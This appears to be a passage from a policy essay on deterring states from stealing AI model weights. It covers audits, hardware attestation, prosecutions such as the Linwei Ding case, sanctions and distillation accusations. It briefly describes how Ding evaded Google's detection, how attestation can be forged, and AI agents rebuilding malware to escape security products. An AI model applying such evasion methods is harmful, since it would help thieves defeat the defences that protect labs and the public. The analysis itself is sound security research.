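| AAL-3, high | Years of access to everything relevant | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware itself | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

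In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of a few reviews at AAL-1, including METR's first review of an Anthropic report. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

Deterring a state probably takes one of those two levels. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it, which a foreign intelligence service has no reason to assume. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party wouldn't rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. The service also loses little by being skeptical. If it dismisses a true verdict, it wastes one operation, which cost 30 in the example, while believing a false one means giving up a prize worth 1,000.

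### Government assessors

Private testers don't know everything that foreign hackers can do. A government agency may know much more, because it collects intelligence on their tools and may have similar tools of its own. It could test a lab against methods that no private company has seen, so its verdict would be better evidence of whether the lab's defenses can withstand state attackers.

The agency would have to keep that verdict vague. If it announced that a lab had withstood a particular secret technique, foreign services would learn that the agency knew about it. Governments also struggle to hire and keep AI specialists. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision, though they expect AAL-4 to need government help with classified information.

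Anthropic's framework would have labs describe their security publicly in general terms and give an agency detailed documents on request, but labs may hesitate to show the agency their weaknesses. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) testified to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and asked for clarity about when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to agencies. A company that fears disclosure will volunteer less, so the agency will know less about the defenses it is vouching for.

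A government's praise for its own companies' security is also very weak evidence, since it wants rivals to think the companies are well protected whether or not they are. Actions would be more convincing. For example, a government that kept some of its own secrets on a lab's servers would be putting those secrets at risk if the lab's security were weak.

### What a chip can confirm

Hardware can replace some of the trust in people. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of which software is running on a distant machine. It usually works like this:

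1. As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software. A security chip combines each fingerprint with those before it: new total = hash(old total, new fingerprint). Software that loads later can't remove an earlier entry.
2. The verifier, who may be on another continent, sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the total and the random number together, using a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the machine from sending an old report.
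3. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and makes sure the random number is the right one. It then compares the total with the value that approved software would produce.

Outsiders can check which program a machine has loaded without seeing the code. Suppose a lab writes a program that blocks copying of model weights unless two employees approve. An auditor could read the code in private and publish only its fingerprint, which outsiders could then use to confirm that a machine had loaded the program the auditor read. Brundage and colleagues report a related trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia chips to run evaluations without exposing either side's secrets. So far this has involved only small systems that weren't in production.

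Attestation proves what software a machine loaded, but not that the machine is secure. If the two-person program has a flaw, its fingerprint will still match, and may match even after a thief has exploited the flaw. Attestation doesn't cover machines outside the scheme either, so a lab could attest one well-defended server while keeping a second copy of the weights on an ordinary one. Publishing fingerprints can also help attackers, who may recognize one as belonging to a version of a common program with a known weakness.

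The lab also controls the machines. A foreign state relying on attestation, like a cloud customer, would be checking on the operator, the party best placed to tamper with the chips. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the memory of modern servers and extract keys that can be used to forge attestation reports. Auditors at AAL-4 would therefore take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The state would still have to trust the manufacturer, which for advanced AI chips is usually an American company.

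### Proving a fact about a secret warhead

Arms control inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let them learn how it is built. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*, adapted from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

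The inspectors start with a warhead they accept as genuine, such as one they chose at random from a deployed missile. The owner, or host, must then show that a second object matches it. A beam of neutrons hits each object, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to bring every detector to the same total.

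For example, suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads the first with 700 counts and the second with 300. After the measurement, both read about 1,000, as does every other detector, and the inspectors see a blank image. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads about 1,200, which exposes the fake.

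The host might try to load the detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which goes behind the other object. A set made for the fake then has a 50% chance of ending up behind the trusted warhead, where its totals come out wrong. If the inspectors repeat the test five times, a cheating host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection. Glaser, Goldston and other researchers later tested the method with metal cubes in place of warheads.

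A data center lacks most of what makes this kind of inspection possible. There is no trusted example of a secure data center to compare it with, and matching an insecure one would not show that the data center is secure. A warhead also stays the same between inspections, while engineers change a lab's network every day. Inspectors can physically measure whether two objects are alike, but whether a skilled attacker could find a way into a data center depends partly on methods that nobody has invented yet.

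Zero-knowledge proofs could still help with narrower claims about data. A lab could prove that every copying operation in its access log had two approvals, without revealing who approved what. But the proof would apply only to the log, so it would still be valid if someone had copied the weights without leaving an entry.

### When inspection itself is a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no monitoring can do both, so both sides keep arming even though a deal would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the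 Cold War.

Iraq had some reason to fear inspection. United Nations inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to look for banned weapons, but the same access could help a foreign power target the regime. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

An AI lab faces the same trade-off when it lets anyone examine its defenses. Even for the hard lab in the earlier example, an inspection that raised a rival's chance of success by more than two percentage points would invite the attack it was meant to prevent. The trade-off is easiest to manage when outsiders can check something important from a distance. Satellites, for instance, let the superpowers count each other's missile silos without going inside. Networks have no obvious equivalent, because the strength of their defenses isn't visible from outside.

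States have found a partial answer for protecting nuclear materials from theft. A government can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to have foreign experts review its laws, its regulator and the protection of selected sites. The team's report is confidential, though some governments have published versions of theirs. Other countries learn that the host let competent outsiders review its security, but they don't learn details such as the guards' schedules. This mostly reassures governments that already want to be reassured. A state planning a theft would want to know what the experts found, which stays secret.

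### Will the attacker believe the auditor?

A foreign intelligence service may trust an auditor's verdict less than a customer does. The service knows that the lab probably chose and paid the auditor, and that the auditor's government may want the lab to look strong. A few percent of doubt about the verdict is enough to weaken deterrence, even if the service doesn't think the auditor is corrupt.

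Suppose the state thinks a soft lab has a 10% chance of getting a pass by fooling or pressuring the auditor. As calculated earlier, a pass then lowers the state's estimate only to 8.4%, so it attacks. If two independent auditors each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a soft lab, only 1% of soft labs pass both. The estimate falls to 1.9%, and the state doesn't attack. But if there is also a 5% chance that the lab's government would pressure both auditors, about 6% of soft labs pass, the estimate rises to 5.8%, and the state attacks. A second auditor is worth much less if the same people can influence both. That is a good reason for Brundage and colleagues to want AAL-4 teams with no shared dependencies.

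Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors, as warnings about what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor that specialized in them would start out in that position. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, and that an industry fund could pay them. This would make the auditor less dependent on the lab, but a rival state might suspect the agency instead.

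A rival would find it harder to dismiss auditors from several countries, perhaps including one it trusts. But those auditors would also be more likely to take what they learned back to their own countries, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. If there is a 2% chance each week that a change breaks an important control and nobody notices, a lab's defenses have a 35% chance of still being sound a year after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This is better for customers than an old certificate, but a sudden lapse could signal to an attacker that something has just broken. The lab could delay the announcement until it had made repairs, but the public verdict would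 be false until then.

Auditors become targets too, because a firm that examines five labs may hold notes on the weaknesses of all five, and its own security may be worse than theirs. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect themselves in proportion to the access they receive, and would forbid them to copy or keep confidential information. Auditors can also work on the lab's premises, with different people examining different layers, so that no one person can describe the whole defense. This limits what a thief can steal from the auditor, but leaves fewer people able to judge whether the layers work together.

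An auditor with a reputation to lose and a public record of failing labs is the best answer to the attacker's doubts. An observer can learn a lot from the pass rate alone. If only 30% of labs are hard and an auditor passes 95% of all labs, it must be passing at least about 93% of the soft ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that a lab is hard. To deter the state in the example, the auditor could pass no more than about 32% of labs.

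Naming the labs that fail an audit might send attackers to them. The auditor could wait until each lab had repaired its weaknesses and then publish the original result, which would show outsiders how strict the auditor was without revealing weaknesses that attackers could still use. But reputation is a weaker safeguard here than in accounting, because a theft of weights from a lab with a clean audit may never become known, whereas Enron's collapse exposed its auditor.

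## Do prosecutions and public accusations deter states?

While an auditor can tell attackers that a lab's defenses are probably strong, a prosecutor can tell them that someone noticed a particular theft, traced it and punished the thief. In the decision rule, such a case raises q, the chance of being caught, and L, the loss that follows. The prosecutor also needn't describe anyone's current defenses, since trials usually concern thefts from years earlier.

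Criminal charges are harder to fake than a statement to the press. In *Persistent Enforcement*, a study of American charges against state-linked hackers, Hinck and Maurer (2020) explain that prosecutors must first convince a grand jury or a judge that they have probable cause. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt at a public trial. A government with weak evidence would hesitate to bring charges, but it risks much less if the defendant is a foreign officer who will never come to court.

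News of a theft can also make theft look easier. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1,000, an operation costs 20 and being caught costs 100. If a trial doubles q from 10% to 20%, the chance of success that a state needs to justify an attack rises from 3% to 4%. But if the trial also raises the state's estimate of its own chance from 2% to 5%, it has encouraged an attack that the state would not otherwise have tried.

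### What the evidence gives away

Evidence that convinces a jury also shows a hacker's colleagues how investigators caught him. Hinck and Maurer point out that intelligence is often inadmissible in court, or would expose its source if prosecutors used it. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought it would be very hard to prove the charges without revealing a lot about how the United States spies on China.

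Defendants can exploit their right to see evidence. In *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (2020), Hinck and Maurer discuss the Justice Department's decision to drop charges against two Russian companies accused of online election interference. One of them, Concord Management, had sent American lawyers to fight the case, which entitled it to see evidence without any of its staff in Russia risking arrest.

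Trade secret cases also expose the victim's defenses. American law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors have to describe some of those measures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, has about a page on Google's security. Google logged certain data transfers and employees' uploads to file-sharing services. It raised an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, and it automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China, North Korea or Iran.

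A company can reveal most of these measures fairly safely, and prosecutors left out the settings. The account of how Ding got around the measures is more useful to a thief.

### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps chips run AI programs efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. He copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

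| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to his personal account |
| June 2022 | The head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offers him the job of chief technology officer |
| May 2, 2023 | He finishes this series of uploads, which comes to more than 500 files |
| By May 30, 2023 | He founds his own AI company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| November 24, 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
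| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account, and Google notices within six days |
| December 8, 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of his presentation in Beijing, searches its records and finds the earlier uploads |
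| January 6, 2024 | The FBI carries out its first search |

Google discovered the main theft 587 days after it began and almost eight months after it ended. Footage from an office entrance also showed investigators that another employee had scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China, which made it look as if Ding had come to work.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips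 into one machine. The local U.S. attorney said the verdict showed that such theft "will not go unpunished".

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The government is appealing the decision on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

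### Does the case show strength or weakness?

Once Google had a reason to look, its records let it reconstruct uploads from a year and a half earlier. The FBI acted eight days later, one day before Ding's flight. An employee thinking of doing the same now knows that logs may preserve the evidence. He also knows that Google noticed Ding's December uploads within days, so its detection may have improved since 2022.

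But Google had already caught Ding once without discovering the larger theft. On December 8 he assured the company that he had deleted everything. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so after he gave that assurance. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had given a presentation to a room of investors, which a spy wouldn't have done.

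Chhabria wrote in his opinion that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganized thief could go unnoticed for nineteen months, a foreign intelligence service might reasonably expect a trained one to do better.

The punishment was also mild compared with the rewards. Rongshu had offered Ding about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock, so the restitution equals about thirteen months of that salary. He also lost his career at Google and nearly a year of freedom. That would deter many engineers, but it might not deter someone who expected to build a valuable company.

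The case is weaker evidence about model weights, because Ding stole know-how, which is harder to guard than weights. A company that often misses stolen documents could still be good at stopping the theft of weights.

A state has information about detection that the public lacks, because it knows how many of its own thefts never led to charges. Suppose an intelligence service has carried out ten similar thefts, only one of which led to a prosecution, and wants to know whether companies catch 5% of thieves or 50%. Exactly one prosecution in ten is about 32 times as likely if they catch 5%. Still, one prosecution should make the service slightly more cautious than none would. Some of the other nine thefts may also have been detected, because victims may have kept quiet or prosecutors may have sealed the charges in the hope of an arrest.

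### The insider and the officer abroad

Prosecutions most threaten people the police can arrest. An employee of an American lab has a home, a salary and perhaps a family in the country, while the intelligence officer who recruits him can stay abroad. Hinck and Maurer counted 93 foreign nationals charged since 2014 in 24 cases that involved, or seemed to involve, state-backed hacking or influence operations. Only 6%, or about six people, had been arrested.

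The low arrest rate matters even if investigators identify the right person. Suppose a state loses 100 from an arrest but only 2 from a public accusation without one. With arrests in 6% of cases, its average loss from being caught is about 8 instead of 100. In the earlier example, that lowers the chance of success a state needs from 3% to about 2.1%, which is almost what it would be if the state lost nothing by being caught.

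Convicting insiders can still deter states indirectly. If employees fear prison, a recruiter has to approach more of them, offer more money and accept a greater risk that one reports him. Some employees will also refuse any amount, which lowers the operation's chance of success. Those refusals matter more to a state than the higher payments, since paying an insider $10 million instead of $1 million is a small extra cost for weights worth $1 billion.

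Even with the thief in custody, prosecutors may fail to connect him to a government. At Ding's trial, they showed that he had applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Judge Chhabria found this insufficient. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he said the evidence merely suggested that Ding came to intend "to make money off the Chinese government". No evidence showed that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it secrets.

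The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that prosecutors proved a theft but not a state's involvement. There may have been no state involved. But a state that did want an engineer's files could learn from the ruling that private companies make good intermediaries, because prosecutors would have to show what the engineer knew or intended about the state behind them.

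### The officers charged in 2014

In May 2014, the United States for the first time publicly charged state-sponsored hackers with crimes against American companies, as WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* recounts. Prosecutors accused five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, of stealing intellectual property and legal strategies from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa.

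In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. Many people credited the agreement partly to the charges. That November, James Lewis, an American cyber policy specialist, said the charges had produced "an amazing effect in China".

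The agreement wasn't legally binding, and it didn't prohibit spying for national security. A government that stole model weights for its military or intelligence services could argue that it had kept its promise, even if a company later used the same weights.

Chinese hacking did appear to decline, but the agreement can't have started the decline. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It found that successful break-ins had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

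The charges came just before the decline and may have caused it, but the timing also fits other causes. FireEye mentioned Xi's political and military reforms, public exposure of Chinese operations, and action by the American government. The charges were themselves both exposure and government action, and one decline in one country isn't enough to separate the effects of these factors. The evidence on LoJack, the hidden car tracker, was much better because it was introduced in different places at different times.

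A drop in detected intrusions can also mean that hackers have become harder to notice. If investigators detect 60 of 100 intrusions one year and 30 of 100 the next, the count halves even though the number of intrusions is the same. This is a particular problem when the government has just published how it caught someone, because other hackers can use the details to avoid detection.

### The argument that indictments failed

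Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, call the strategy "a magnificent failure" when judged by its public aims. They accept that charges embarrass hackers and stop them from traveling, but doubt that such minor consequences can change a government's policy when the stolen information is worth billions of dollars.

They attribute the apparent decline mainly to two other developments. Chinese hackers became more skilled at hiding their tracks or their links to the state, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign and centralization of power suppressed unauthorized hacking by freelancers. Some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise. By late 2018, American officials were reporting that commercial theft had fully resumed.

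*Attribution by Indictment* cites a 2015 newspaper report that China had shifted commercial hacking from its military to a civilian agency after the American charges. If the report is right, the charges would have influenced China, but by displacing the hacking, which is not what the victims wanted.

Goldsmith and Williams also argue that accusations can do harm. When a government announces large losses and then does little about them, other countries learn that its companies are poorly defended and that thieves go unpunished. Secret retaliation doesn't solve this problem, because other countries don't see it. Robert Williams made a similar criticism in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, after the United States charged Chinese hackers over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax, calling indictments alone "a hopelessly anemic response"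 to a breach of that size.

How much such publicity emboldens other states depends on what they already know. An indictment may teach a state that has never tried to steal from American companies a lot about how weak they are, but it teaches little to one that has been stealing from them for a decade. Goldsmith and Williams also acknowledge that charges might work in combination with trade measures or secret operations that outsiders can't observe. The public record is therefore better evidence that charges didn't stop Chinese theft than that they had no effect on it.

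### The defense of indictments

Hinck and Maurer agree that the effect of charges on foreign governments is unclear. They propose "persistent enforcement", and they argue for charges as a way to disrupt hackers' work rather than as a deterrent. Charges can give the police a legal basis for seizing web domains and online accounts. They can also reveal a group's tools and methods, so that other potential victims can watch for them.

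Charges also make accusations more convincing to allies and the public. When President Trump disputed American intelligence agencies' conclusion that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, two detailed indictments in 2018 helped to support the agencies' conclusion. Hinck and Maurer argue that, over time, charges can contribute to international rules about what governments may do online. Goldsmith and Williams reply that a rule doesn't exist when China and others keep breaking it with few consequences.

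The argument from disruption is more persuasive, because disruption can work even if the attacker doesn't change its mind. If hackers have to replace their servers and tools after every indictment, each operation takes more work. But AI is making replacement easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had recognized its malicious software. When one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it escaped detection again. Publishing details of such a group's tools may now delay the group much less than when Hinck and Maurer wrote.

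Judging by the same report, publicly accusing a state seems to be getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a well-funded government was behind it. Anthropic warns that this sign is no longer reliable, because AI lets individuals run operations that once required many specialists.

Hinck and Maurer note that a company that blames a foreign government for a breach can often avoid hard questions about its security, because attention turns to what Washington should do. A lab might therefore prefer to have lost its weights to a famous intelligence agency than to an ordinary criminal, so outsiders should treat its first account of a theft with some caution.

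### Sanctions on those who benefit

The United States has recently started to punish foreign businesses connected to thefts. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act on February 24, 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies accused of dealing in stolen trade secrets. In October it sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding: Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up program that had bought shares in Zhisuan; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus.

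Sanctions avoid two of the difficulties prosecutors faced. Officials don't need to arrest anyone or prove that Ding intended to help the Chinese government. They could sanction Zhisuan for knowingly taking part in or benefiting from a significant theft. Investors who want to do business abroad may now ask harder questions about where a founder's technology came from. The effect could resemble the threat LoJack posed to chop shops.

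An intelligence service doesn't need investors, though. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It said the country's progress in AI has "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response. Goldsmith and Williams had warned in 2018 that sanctions could provoke retaliation against American companies in China. A government that fears such retaliation may use sanctions too rarely for anyone to expect them.

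### The distillation accusations of 2026

The largest recent accusation concerned distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused China-based companies of using it to extract the abilities of leading American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Their advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called the activity "industrial-scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Anthropic's September report also listed distillation among seven kinds of misuse the company had disrupted. An illicit distillation case was the only one in the report that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

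Beijing didn't back down and instead threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The sanctions that followed in October were for the theft of Google's files, not for distillation.

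Distillation is a weak test of whether public accusations deter China from taking American AI, because it isn't itself illegal. AI developers use it routinely, often on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing models, but violating those terms is very different from hacking into a server. Chinese officials could therefore defend distillation openly, whereas they deny stealing trade secrets. Xi's 2015 promise concerned theft, and he probably wouldn't regard it as covering distillation.

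A distiller can also sign up as a customer, so an attempt costs little and usually risks only a closed account. Even partial success is useful. If a distiller opens 1,000 accounts and the company closes 900, the other 100 keep collecting answers, whereas a thief who has copied only a tenth of a model's weights can't run the model. Martindale adds that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but will find it harder to stop distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

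A company that continues to distill after such an accusation may still be afraid to steal weights. If it stops, that might only be because the American companies blocked its accounts, or because its own models became good enough that it no longer needed the American ones.
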